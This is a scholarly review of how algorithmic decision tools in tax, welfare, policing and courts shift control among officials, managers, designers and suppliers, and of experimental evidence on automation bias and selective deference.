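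The claim that staff lose their skills is the least tested part of the case against decision tools. Bainbridge reasoned from plants and cockpits, and an announcement about working hours is no evidence of whether anyone has forgotten how to do the work. A long-serving caseworker who reads files every day may lose very little. An office could test this fairly easily by having experienced and newer staff decide the same cases without the score. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. A benefits office could hold back the score for a few cases a week, which would keep its staff in practice and show how they compare with the tool.

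### Danaher's threat of algocracy

John Danaher, a legal scholar in Ireland, turned worries of this sort into a formal argument about political legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to impose its decisions on people. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. The word is meant to be neutral, and it covers tools that merely advise. Danaher sets aside the complaint that governments gather personal data covertly. The argument concerns opacity:

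1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits the scope for both.
3. So reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's argument is modeled on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make a decision legitimate, and some people are better at finding them, it seems those people should have power. Estlund objects that citizens are owed reasons they can understand, which experts may be unable to give. Danaher thinks the same objection applies to algorithms, probably with more force.

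Premise (1) is more moderate than it looks, because Danaher holds that legitimacy depends on outcomes as well as procedure. But it does require that taxpayers be able to examine and criticise the factors a tool relies on, though not every technical detail, rather than just know that it picks out likely evaders. Few existing procedures meet this standard. Danaher concedes that nobody understands all the reasons for the decisions that affect them, and that deferring to experts is already normal, but sees this as a compromise to be overcome if possible. On this reading, (1) states an ideal that governments meet to some degree, and a tool threatens legitimacy only if it reduces people's understanding.

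Danaher gives three reasons for (2). Trade secrets and official secrecy protect many systems, learned models are hard to interpret, and programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones until the useful output depends on how all of them interact. The example is an Amazon warehouse, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. Very different products sit side by side, so workers can't find anything without the software's directions. No one could run this arrangement by hand, even though everyone understands its purpose.

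Institutions can address secrecy and the use of learned models when they choose what to buy. The interaction between systems is more worrying, because tools that are readable individually can be incomprehensible in combination. An agency might use one tool to match records, another to flag risks and a third to schedule visits, with a different team responsible for each. But Danaher's evidence for (2) consists of a warehouse example and some general features of software. It doesn't measure how much officials or citizens understood before and after a tool was introduced. Claim (2) is too strong as an account of what reliance on algorithms always does, though it is plausible as a warning about what happens when nobody prevents it.

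The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only that a threat exists, and that threat must be weighed against the benefits. Danaher therefore rejects resistance, meaning attempts to block or dismantle such systems. The technology is already everywhere and often unnoticed. More importantly, it can help understaffed tax agencies find evaders they would otherwise miss, and if designers take care, software may be less prone than officials to unconscious bias. Giving up these benefits would also be a moral loss.

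Danaher then considers four ways of keeping the systems while preserving human participation. The most practical is human review. It fails if the reviewer can't interpret the model, and if the law requires interpretable models, most citizens and courts will still need experts to explain them, so rule by experts replaces rule by algorithm. A second proposal is to enhance people's mental abilities with drugs or implants, but modest enhancement would not bring anyone close to understanding a model built on billions of data points. A third is for citizens to record what officials do, which gives them more data but no better understanding of an algorithm.

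The last proposal is for people to partner with their own algorithms. Most people would have to rely on others to build these, and large organisations would still hold the best data. Danaher also notes that in chess teams combining a person with a computer, top-ranked players could be poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often. If the best human contribution is to defer, partnership may hasten the loss of understanding. Merging minds with machines would go further, but Danaher calls this fanciful and doubts that the idea of an individual moral agent would survive it.

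The paper ends by suggesting that combining human review and enhancement might work, and that it may be "relatively easy" to write reviewability into law. But it argued earlier that technical, economic and political interests might prevent tools from being restricted to those that people can understand. That more pessimistic passage seems closer to the rest of the argument.

Danaher overstates the objection to human review as it applies to the people who run decision tools. If only a few experts understand how the state decides, supporters of democracy have reason to worry, but a minister who employs those experts and can dismiss them still has a good deal of control. Governments have always depended on actuaries, engineers and economists whose work their political heads could not check. So half of Danaher's case against human review is about the public losing control over government, and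 someone could accept that half while believing that decision tools make governments stronger.

### Delegation and failure by success

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, approach the use of AI from political science, as a form of delegation: a principal hands a task to an agent and must make sure the agent does it properly. Parliaments delegate to ministries, and ministries to their staff. Wuttke and colleagues identify three tensions that arise when the agent is an AI system: whether anyone can assess its decisions, whether the principal can reverse the delegation, and whether people can contest the results.

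These correspond closely to opacity, dependence and the duty to answer for a decision. The model adds an account of how an institution might lose control without anyone making a bad decision. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure-by-success", because early gains hide the long-term risks. A tool that works at first can therefore do far more damage than one that fails in its first year. For example, a tax office might try a tool on one kind of return, find that it works, then extend it to other kinds and move the auditors elsewhere. Each step would be reasonable given the results of the one before, but after several years the office would rely on the tool for most of its work and have few people left who could assess or replace it.

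An ordinary agent may have its own interests, which principals manage through pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal. These incentives don't work on software, so assessment becomes more important. But using software to score fraud risk also avoids some familiar problems, such as agents who take bribes or put their careers first.

Wuttke and colleagues tested public reactions to AI in tax administration, welfare and law enforcement in a preregistered survey experiment. Descriptions of the AI that emphasised efficiency raised respondents' trust but lowered their sense of control. Descriptions that highlighted the risks of delegation sharply lowered both.

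The experiment measured how much control citizens felt they had, not how much officials actually had, and nobody in it ran a decision tool. It is unsurprising that people reported feeling less in control after reading that a system is hard to understand, reverse or contest. The response to efficiency is more interesting, because if good performance makes the public more trusting even as they feel less in control, there will be little political pressure to stop while stopping is still easy. This makes failure by success more plausible, but only a study that followed real offices over several years could show that it happens.

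*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* applies the same theory but treats the decision-makers as the agents, who may hide behind an algorithm they chose themselves. A benefits director who tells an angry claimant that the computer is too complicated to explain may be unable to get an explanation, or may be making an excuse. The claimant can't tell which, and surveying claimants wouldn't settle it. A researcher would have to check whether the director can get an explanation when it matters to the office.

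### Human opacity

Defenders of decision tools reply that officials were never transparent either. Coglianese, for example, argues that government already runs on human algorithms. Danaher partly agrees, accepting that experts may know more than they can explain. Large bureaucracies are also opaque because a decision may pass through several departments, each applying its own guidance, so that no single person could give the full reason for it.

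The reply does succeed against anyone who objects to a tool merely because nobody can fully explain it. The same objection would rule out the office's caseworkers, since nobody can fully explain their decisions either.

But institutions have developed ways of dealing with the opacity of human judgment over a long time. They require officials to give reasons, let claimants appeal to someone else, and train and supervise new staff. A manager can ask a caseworker why a file looked suspicious and ask again if the answer makes no sense. The answer may be a rationalisation, but having to give a reason that a colleague or a court will accept still limits what the caseworker can do. Caseworkers also make different mistakes, so a claimant whom one misjudges has some chance with another. That chance may be much smaller if the second official looks at the same score.

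The reply also assumes that the tool replaces the official. A tool that decides by itself replaces one kind of opacity with another, and an institution may reasonably prefer the tool because it can be tested quickly on thousands of files. But an advisory tool adds the opacity of its score to that of the official who reads it. When a judge jails a defendant with a high score, observers and even the judge may not know why the score was high or how much it influenced the decision.

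## The view that control moves to designers, managers and suppliers

*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) draws on interviews with 27 people working on machine learning models for public bodies in five countries. One interviewee was the former head of a programme in which the police in one country used machine learning to direct helicopter pilots and motorcycle officers. According to this interviewee, the pilots disliked it because they were used to deciding for themselves whether to turn left or right. The motorcycle officers, who went from one high-risk area to the next making arrests, said this was why they had joined the police.

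Pilots and motorcyclists would have disagreed about whether the tool empowered them, although both followed directions that somebody else had set. People who believe that control moves conclude that the question has no single answer, because several kinds of people run a tool and one may gain control that another loses.

This view is easy to overstate. A planner can take over a pilot's choice of where to fly a helicopter, but visibility can be lost without anyone else gaining it. In Nissewaard, the supplier took over much of the investigators' choice of files, but at first hardly anyone could explain a score.

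### From the street to the system

In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how large Dutch agencies that decide on benefits, taxes and fines had changed in three stages. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) retells and updates this account.

In the first stage, officials handled cases one at a time and usually knew the applicant. Many policy areas had almost no detailed rules, and until the end of the 1980s the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative cases. Officials relied on informal office codes instead. Female students, for example, received smaller study grants because officials assumed women could sew their own clothes.

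At first, computers only printed these decisions neatly. Later the software supplied standard paragraphs, and then it worked out the decision itself. The official became a "screen-level bureaucrat" who typed in the information from forms and checked the results. An official who disliked a result could still enter the facts differently.

In the 1990s agencies also automated the entry of forms, which citizens later filled in online. The people who build and refine the software became the core of the agency, although they never see an individual case. Bovens and Zouridis called this kind of agency a system-level bureaucracy. Its managers mainly watch the volume of output, and legislators sometimes adapt the law to suit the software.

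In 2014, software at the Dutch Social Insurance Bank decided 77% of child benefit cases without an official. The tax authority's software decides about 90% of the 11 million returns filed each year. Officials handle the other 1.1 million, but fraud-risk rules in the software choose which ones.

The 2002 account was about programmers who turn legislation into written rules. Zouridis and colleagues add a newer group, data analysts who search an agency's records for patterns. Analysts at the agency that collects traffic fines work out which debts are worth pursuing, and the tax authority has announced that data analysis will replace its fraud-risk rules.

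Zouridis and colleagues leave artificial intelligence aside, but learned models complicate the claim that discretion moves to the designer. A programmer who writes a rule to investigate anyone with three undeclared cars has made a choice and can defend it. An analyst who trains a model chooses its data and what it predicts, but nobody writes the resulting rule. The analyst therefore gains only some of the discretion that the caseworker loses, and nobody holds the rest.

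The same can happen to written rules. The child benefit and tax systems had grown for so many years that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. This makes mistakes hard to undo. If an agency records a decision about someone as a two-digit code and later retracts the decision, its staff may be unable to delete the code and only able to add a note that it is wrong.

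The evidence that front-line officials lost discretion in these agencies is strong, since software now makes most decisions. Whether programmers escaped their managers' control is less clear. At the fines agency, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes improvements, but managers decide which ones to adopt. Zouridis and colleagues acknowledge that formal authority has not changed and that nobody has systematically examined whether democratic checks on developers have become stronger. They think the developers steer much of the work in practice, because managers can only choose among the ideas that reach them.

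They also limit their claims to agencies that process huge numbers of similar cases, such as tax returns. A social worker deciding whether a child is safe at home does a very different job.

### Discretion that officials keep

Scholars use the term "curtailment thesis" for the claim that software takes discretion away from officials. The opposing "enablement thesis" is that officials keep their discretion and may even gain some, because software gives them better information or takes over routine work.

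Some support for this reply comes from research on system-level agencies themselves. Zouridis and colleagues report that Jorna and Wagenaar's 2007 study of two Dutch cases found that officials still had discretion to interpret the rules, although the software concealed it.

This can happen in American courts. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, 48 of them in Virginia. Before a bail hearing in Virginia, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant in jail and fills in a points-based risk assessment, which all 35 of the state's pretrial agencies use. Defendants count as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week or are the main carer for a child or another adult. One officer didn't care whether defendants declared their income, because he thought the question was about how they structured their time. A stricter colleague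 could give the same defendant a different score.

Virginia's officers may also openly override the tool's recommendation, but they then have to give the court a written reason, which they don't have to do when they interpret "employed" generously. People outside the pretrial agency can also affect whether a defendant gets a score. Officers in one place suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined their interviews, to avoid arranging them. Without an interview there is no score, and a judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate.

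Riley's interviews show that officials keep some control but that managers lose sight of it. In another state, the criminal justice agency told counties to fill in the software's fields however made most sense to them. A manager comparing those counties' scores would see numbers that looked comparable but were based on different definitions, whereas an old-fashioned file made it obvious that somebody had used their judgement.

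Other research finds that officials value the tools. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed front-line officials and found that they most often combined a tool's advice with their own judgement. Some ignored the tools, and few simply deferred to them. But people may not notice their own automation bias, so interviews are a weak test of how common it is.

Trelleborg, a town in southern Sweden, went further and automated decisions on social assistance. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, conclude that this had a positive effect on officials' discretion, mainly in terms of ethical, democratic and professional values. Their evidence was eleven interviews with two politicians, three managers and two caseworkers, along with documents and the online application process. Two caseworkers are too few to show how the staff experienced the change.

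The study also shows how broadly researchers use the idea of enablement. Its list of values comes from Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, which catalogued what governments hope to achieve with information technology. The list includes revealing the reasons for decisions, making officials follow the rules, and cutting costs by empowering unqualified staff. The last would enable a new recruit to do work that used to need an experienced caseworker, who might reasonably describe the same change as curtailment.

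The two theses conflict less than their names suggest. For example, a pretrial officer in Virginia can decide whether a defendant counts as employed, but not whether employment should matter.

### The cage in Berlin and the colleague in Amsterdam

In 2021, Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels tested whether software by itself determines who gains control, in which case similar tools should have similar effects everywhere. They compared the Berlin and Amsterdam police forces, which used comparable technology to predict where crime is likely to happen but were organised differently. They read policy documents, interviewed people at several levels of each force, and coded the interviews by what people could do with the system, what they thought they should do with it, and what they believed it was. Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises the results.

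KrimPro, Berlin's system for predicting burglaries, divides the city into about 4,500 squares of 400 by 400 metres and gives each one a daily risk score. A square marked high-risk stays marked for three days. A staff unit sends colour-coded maps to the local police as PDF files. The local officers had received no training in the system and regarded it as a black box. They accepted it as a valid source of intelligence but disputed that it made their work more efficient. They also felt strong pressure to follow it.

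Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System also colours areas on a map, from yellow for a slightly raised risk to red for a high one. Most of the force never sees the map. Intelligence specialists use it to prepare weekly reports and daily briefings for officers on the street, and they can choose which types of crime to display. The force expects them to add their own knowledge and has a policy on how to use the system. Most interviewees found the system helpful, although a minority of the specialists thought it added nothing.

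Meijer and colleagues call the Berlin pattern an "algorithmic cage", in which the system reinforces existing forms of control, and the Amsterdam pattern an "algorithmic colleague", in which it reinforces professional judgement. They attribute the difference to each force fitting the tool to its existing organisation. Managers in Berlin monitored whether officers complied, while managers in Amsterdam insisted that people use the system but did not monitor how they used it. The Berlin force also saw its legitimacy as coming from running a rational organisation, whereas the Amsterdam force saw it as coming from the quality of its officers' work.

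The comparison is good evidence against the idea that predictive software must turn officers into functionaries. It is weaker evidence about which feature of an organisation matters, because Berlin differed from Amsterdam in its training, its supervision and how maps reached officers on the street, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The tools also differed. Amsterdam's specialists could switch between types of crime, which gave them more control than Berlin's officers had when they opened a PDF. A designer could have given Berlin's officers the same option without changing the culture of the force.

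It was also mainly the specialists who worked with the system. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, in *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, observed predictive policing in use and found that it gave rise to a new occupation, the intelligence officer. These officers were supposed only to help the police make sense of the software's output, but they increasingly influenced what the police did. An Amsterdam patrol officer who hears at a briefing where to go may have little more say than one in Berlin, but in Amsterdam a person has looked at the map first and can answer questions about it.

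In Berlin, control seems to have moved upwards. Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021) found in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations* that KrimPro shaped officers' professional assessments and centralised control over complex police work. This change therefore supports the optimists' claim at headquarters and the pessimists' claim at local stations.

### Policy made in the code

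Other developers also make policy choices while building models, as Nissewaard's supplier did. Kersing (2026) argues in a doctoral thesis that claims of objectivity hide the political choices made in designing data-driven technologies. The interviews by Veale and colleagues include insiders' accounts of some of these choices.

Designers choose what a tool predicts. A modeller in a justice ministry wanted to predict reoffending, but the available records showed only convictions. The modeller left race out because courts might be more likely to convict members of some races. A senior foreign academic had asked why the ministry did not use such a predictive variable, and the modeller regarded leaving it out as an ethical decision. The decision was defensible, but it seems odd for a modeller to make it.

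People sometimes shape a model's data without meaning to. In one police force, an intelligence officer followed up a tip about human trafficking at car washes. The force had few other reports of trafficking, so a model trained on its reports began to predict trafficking at car washes. The modeller found this loop hard to explain to superiors. In the same force, a mother called the police whenever her child was out after ten at night, and a missing-persons model began to predict that children would go missing at ten. The modeller removed her calls from the data by hand.

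Managers may approve a threshold without realising that it determines which mistakes a tool makes. The same modeller was building a tool to predict road accidents from 40 million records, very few of which involved a crash. Even a tool that never predicted a crash would almost always be right. Senior managers thought it was great that the tool's accuracy looked like 100%, but only one in five of the crashes it predicted happened. A manager who sees only the accuracy figure cannot weigh missed crashes against false alarms.

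The default way of using a tool also affects how much discretion its users have. One police force showed officers its predictions and let them choose, so an officer could decide that the third area on the list was the most likely. Another asked its ethics committee how to use a list ranked by the vulnerability of victims. The committee told it to work down the list in order, although professional judgement could always override the system. The difference in discretion between the two forces had nothing to do with how the models made predictions.

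One tax agency deliberately withheld some information about its model from its auditors. It told them what the model was built to find, such as businesses likely to go bankrupt within six months, but not why the model had selected a particular business. The head of analytics worried that auditors who knew the risk indicators would base their investigations on those instead of the model's output. Managers used the opacity to control their staff. An auditor at that agency might think that nobody can read the model, although the analysts can.

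However, managers who can refuse to use a model have considerable power over its designers. Several tax agencies could have built neural networks but often chose simpler models, because the managers who used the results wanted to understand them. A contractor building a risk score for gang members and knife crime cut the number of variables from 18,000 to eight. The contractor had agreed with the police beforehand on a target of around 75% accuracy, and the police preferred a model they could follow to a more accurate one. Many interviewees judged a model's success mainly by whether the client bought it or the department used it.

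These interviews date from late 2016, and the sample was not meant to be representative. Most interviewees built or managed models, so they were better placed to describe the choices in the code than how auditors or patrol officers felt about those choices.

### Buying a tool as making policy

Managers have less of this power when the designer works for an outside company. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that an American agency that buys a learned model is making policy without the procedures that policy requires. Building a model involves decisions about what to optimise, what to predict, which data to learn from and how officials will use the result. If an agency made these decisions itself, it would be expected under administrative law to consult experts, give reasons and let the public take part. But the law treats a software contract as an ordinary purchase.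 Procurement rules protect aims such as a good price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result.

Suppose two companies offer a city a fraud score. One has tuned its model to miss very little fraud, but it would send investigators to 900 honest families a year. The other would send them to 300 honest families but miss more fraud. The council could spend months debating which is better. If the tender covers only price and delivery, the city will choose the cheaper bid, and the council may never learn that the models differed in this way.

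Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that Wisconsin, too, apparently left a decision to its supplier, in this case how COMPAS should use gender. A Wisconsin court had used a COMPAS score when it sentenced Eric Loomis. The state's supreme court forbids judges to use gender as a factor in sentencing. The state said that it used the same assessment for men and women, but then compared each offender with a group of the same gender. A raw score in the top tenth among women might be only in the top third among men, so identical answers could put a woman in a higher risk category. The courts never established how COMPAS used gender, and the US government cited this uncertainty when it advised the US Supreme Court not to hear the case.

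The state could hardly have defended a choice it didn't know it had made, and Mulligan and Bamberger say such ignorance is common. They cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, supplied both the algorithm and details of how it was developed. An agency may know what it refuses to disclose, and most of the courts that received requests claimed to be exempt. But in most cases the documents showed that the agency itself had no access to the algorithm or the process that produced it. Most public bodies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would measure success.

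When a supplier keeps its formula secret, it weakens the agency more than it weakens the public. Citizens can at least complain to the agency, while the agency can only ask the supplier, whose duty to answer depends on the contract.

Mulligan and Bamberger would require reasoned decision-making for choices that limit an agency's future discretion or involve a choice between values. This limit is a sensible response to the objection that governments have always bought things with policies built into them, and that an agency would never finish a project if every line of code needed a public hearing. But it assumes that someone in the agency can recognise such a choice. For example, the official who signs the contract would have to know that "norming by gender" is more than a technical setting.

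Suppliers can also bring one government's policy into another country. The head of analytics at a European tax agency told Veale and colleagues that a large company was selling models trained elsewhere to a poorer European country. The buyer seemed unwilling to pay for staff who could understand or adapt the models. Such a country would enforce its own tax law with rules derived from taxpayers in other countries.

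### Tools built in-house

A public body can keep more control by building its own tools. The modellers in tax agencies and ministries who spoke to Veale and colleagues knew which variables they excluded and could say why. One kept an informal list of variables to leave out, including age and location, although the law allowed both. At another agency, a new model correctly refused deductions that the agency had wrongly allowed in earlier years, and many taxpayers called to complain. The agency built a second tool that gave call-centre staff an explanation for each caller. An agency that had bought a model it could not inspect might have had to negotiate with its supplier before adding such a tool.

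Managers can ask questions about a tool built in-house, but they might not. An in-house modeller decided whether to use race to predict reoffending. But because the modeller works for the ministry, a minister who disagrees can order a change without renegotiating a contract.

The control may also depend on very few people. One manager called their modeller "the single point of failure for the entire force". Other employers often poach such staff, and several interviewees had recently changed jobs or were about to. An agency that loses its only modeller still owns the code, but it may be no better able to change the model than an agency that bought one.

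The practices around a model are also harder to transfer than the software. In one predictive policing project, analysts checked the maps before passing them to the people who planned patrols. When other precincts adopted the software, they sometimes gave this job to someone who was not quite qualified for it. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022) reports a two-year study of an American child-welfare agency. Caseworkers there found one tool more useful than others, but making it part of their work had taken significant investment from the agency's leaders. Amsterdam's intelligence specialists also cost money, which a force could save by emailing everyone a PDF instead.

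The table shows how the four parts of control tend to move in the cases above. The evidence for suppliers and political heads comes mostly from legal and documentary research.

| Who | Tends to gain or keep | Tends to lose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line officials | Some power to change results, through the facts they enter and through overrides | The choice of which cases to handle; often visibility | Dutch benefit and tax agencies (Zouridis and colleagues); interviews with pretrial officers (Riley); Berlin police (Université Laval) |
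| Managers | Power to set aims and defaults for every case at once, and to reject a tool | Visibility of how staff produce the inputs, and of what performance figures mean | Berlin police (Lorenz and colleagues); interviews with modellers (Veale and colleagues); pretrial agencies (Riley) |
| Designers and analysts inside the institution | A large say in aims, data and thresholds; power to change the tool | Visibility, when old software or a learned model becomes too complex | Interviews with modellers (Veale and colleagues); Dutch case studies (Zouridis and colleagues) |
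| Intelligence specialists | Power to interpret the output and steer colleagues | Little that these studies record | Ethnography of predictive policing (Waardenburg and colleagues); Amsterdam police (Université Laval) |
| Suppliers | Power to set aims through design; visibility that the buyer lacks | Little, unless the contract demands disclosure | The COMPAS case and public records requests (Mulligan and Bamberger) |
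| Political heads | Formal power to approve or stop a tool; the duty to answer for it | Visibility, and with it much of the power to set aims | Legal analysis of procurement (Mulligan and Bamberger); Dutch case studies, which leave the strength of political control open (Zouridis and colleagues) |

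## Do officials defer to the tool?

Officials have some control over a decision tool if they can override it and sometimes do. Critics often point out that overrides are rare, but a high rate of agreement is weak evidence by itself that officials defer to the tool. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100. An official who studied every file and never made a mistake would agree with it 95 times, but so would one who read nothing and changed five results at random. A manager who knew only the agreement rate could not tell which official had read the files.

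Automation bias is undue deference to an automated tool, so researchers testing for it need cases in which the tool is wrong and a baseline for comparison. If officials misjudge 20 of 100 such cases when working alone and 35 when using the tool, the tool has caused 15 extra mistakes. But if they would make the same 35 mistakes after hearing the same bad advice from a colleague, they trust advice too much in general, and replacing the software with a consultant would not help.

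Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, add that a test of whether people defer to a tool must give them some evidence that contradicts it, or they have nothing to weigh against its advice. They argue that earlier experiments on risk scores in American courts lacked both this evidence and a comparable human adviser.

Outside experiments, it may be that nobody knows which cases the tool got wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a person who oversees a hiring tool and must protect applicants from discrimination. European law has so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics to decide what counts as discrimination. When the right decision is unclear, it is hard to show that automation bias led the overseer away from it.

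### Spain's 95%

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer enters the woman's answers in a fixed questionnaire, and a formula turns them into a risk level. Her protection depends on this level and ranges from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, which summarises an outside audit, gives the same figure and concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Officials repeated the figure in The Star's *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*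 (2024), so the later sources may simply be repeating the 2014 result.

The 95% figure does not support Eticas's conclusion without some measure of how often the level was right. It also leaves out what officers do before the formula runs. Pretrial officers in Virginia can change a defendant's score by deciding what counts as a job, and a Spanish officer who fears for a woman may be able to do something similar when filling in the questionnaire. That officer would not need to override the result. If officers can only raise the level, the 95% also includes every case in which an officer thought the level was too high.

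Figures on later violence also don't show whether officers defer to the tool. The Star reports that about 8% of women the system rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, said they had been harmed again. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had received one of these two ratings. These figures are evidence about the formula, but to blame officers' deference, one would need to know whether something in the women's files should have made an officer raise the rating.

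The audit offers a better clue. Officers raise the level less often when they feel overworked, according to an account of the audit in the AI Incident Database. The formula is no more accurate when a police station is busy, so some officers are probably accepting results they would question if they had time. The interior ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments since 2007, according to an elDiario.es report in the AI Incident Database. That is a fair objection to any percentage drawn from the interviews. But the ministry had refused the auditors access to its databases, which could have shown whether busy stations override less.

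### Advice from software and advice from people

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands that meet the conditions they set. Participants imagined sitting on a secondary school's board, which in the Netherlands may include parents and other volunteers. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and half that consultants had. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate.

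The scores and written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed written evaluation, and another teacher had the worst one. Anyone who dismissed the teacher with the 4 was therefore following the score over the written evaluations.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
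| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences in the first two studies could easily be due to chance. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. They answered just after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm. A third of them mentioned the case when asked for an example of algorithms in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference was not significant. The civil servants' caution was probably more a reaction to the news than a settled distrust of software.

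If anything, the participants neglected the score, which doesn't look like automation bias. About nine in ten set it aside because of a few sentences from a personnel officer, even though they believed it was 95% accurate. It isn't clear that they were right to, since the experiment had no correct answer and a board member who took the 95% seriously might have followed the score.

The studies are a limited guide to how officials behave in a working office, because each participant made only one decision, with plenty of time, using a tool they had never seen before. Bainbridge described complacency as the result of watching a system be right for months. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept that officials may defer more after long use of a tool that performs well.

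### Who follows wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point on a task with correct answers. The cadets saw ten pictures of aircraft, each for ten seconds or less, and had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether the aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. They then usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task, were 25 or younger, and had been to university.

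In the easier rounds, where people could check the picture against a guide, the public changed their answer to match wrong advice from an AI in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. These rates are low partly because they also count trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI.

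They think the cadets' military education, which includes training in the use of AI, may explain the gap. It may, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also far better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The adjusted figures allow for this difference in skill, but five practice pictures measure it only roughly.

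As in the Dutch studies, neither group was significantly more willing to change its answer for an AI than for a human analyst. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training as when they read that testing was still going on. This made almost no difference to the public. The experiment cannot show how many people would have changed their minds without any advice, because those who received none had no chance to revise their answer.

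Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high, because they count everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people whose first answer was already right. The 702 members of the public each did five easy rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 trials. The paper's percentages are based on 1,592 trials, but there should have been far fewer if it had left out people who already agreed with the AI.

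The link between skill and resistance to bad advice also appears in research on other professions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. Studies that tested experts on tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of automation bias or none.

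The review covers a small and varied set of studies, many from medicine, and the pattern could have other causes. Ziadeh and Knoche note, for example, that most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. This matters for public offices, where many tools predict fraud, reoffending or unemployment. A caseworker who is an expert on benefit law may still have little idea who will be out of work in a year.

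### Advice that fits what officials already think

Experts who resist bad advice may still follow a tool selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in their second and third studies by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Half of the participants saw a typical Dutch surname. The other half saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. This part of the analysis included only participants of Dutch descent.

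In the second study, 8.6% of participants dismissed the low-scoring teacher when her name was Dutch and 12.3% when it was Moroccan. The researchers take this as evidence of selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The difference is barely statistically significant in their one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the direction they expected (p = 0.042), and is not significant in the more common two-sided test (p = 0.083).

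It is even weaker evidence about software. The share rose from 10.6% to 11.6% among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the score, and from 6.2% to 12.9% among those who thought consultants had. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that a score from a computer makes people feel freer to act on a prejudice.

Contrary to the theory, the civil servants in the third study dismissed the low-scoring teacher more often when her name was Dutch (8.3% of cases) than when it was Moroccan (5.0%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the civil servants did not want to look prejudiced in a survey with links to the government.

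It is harder for officials to make their decisions look good to a researcher when those decisions have real consequences. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson of bail hearings in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one. The judges may have known things about the defendants that the data left out. But in experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, laypeople who saw only what the researchers showed them also followed a score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

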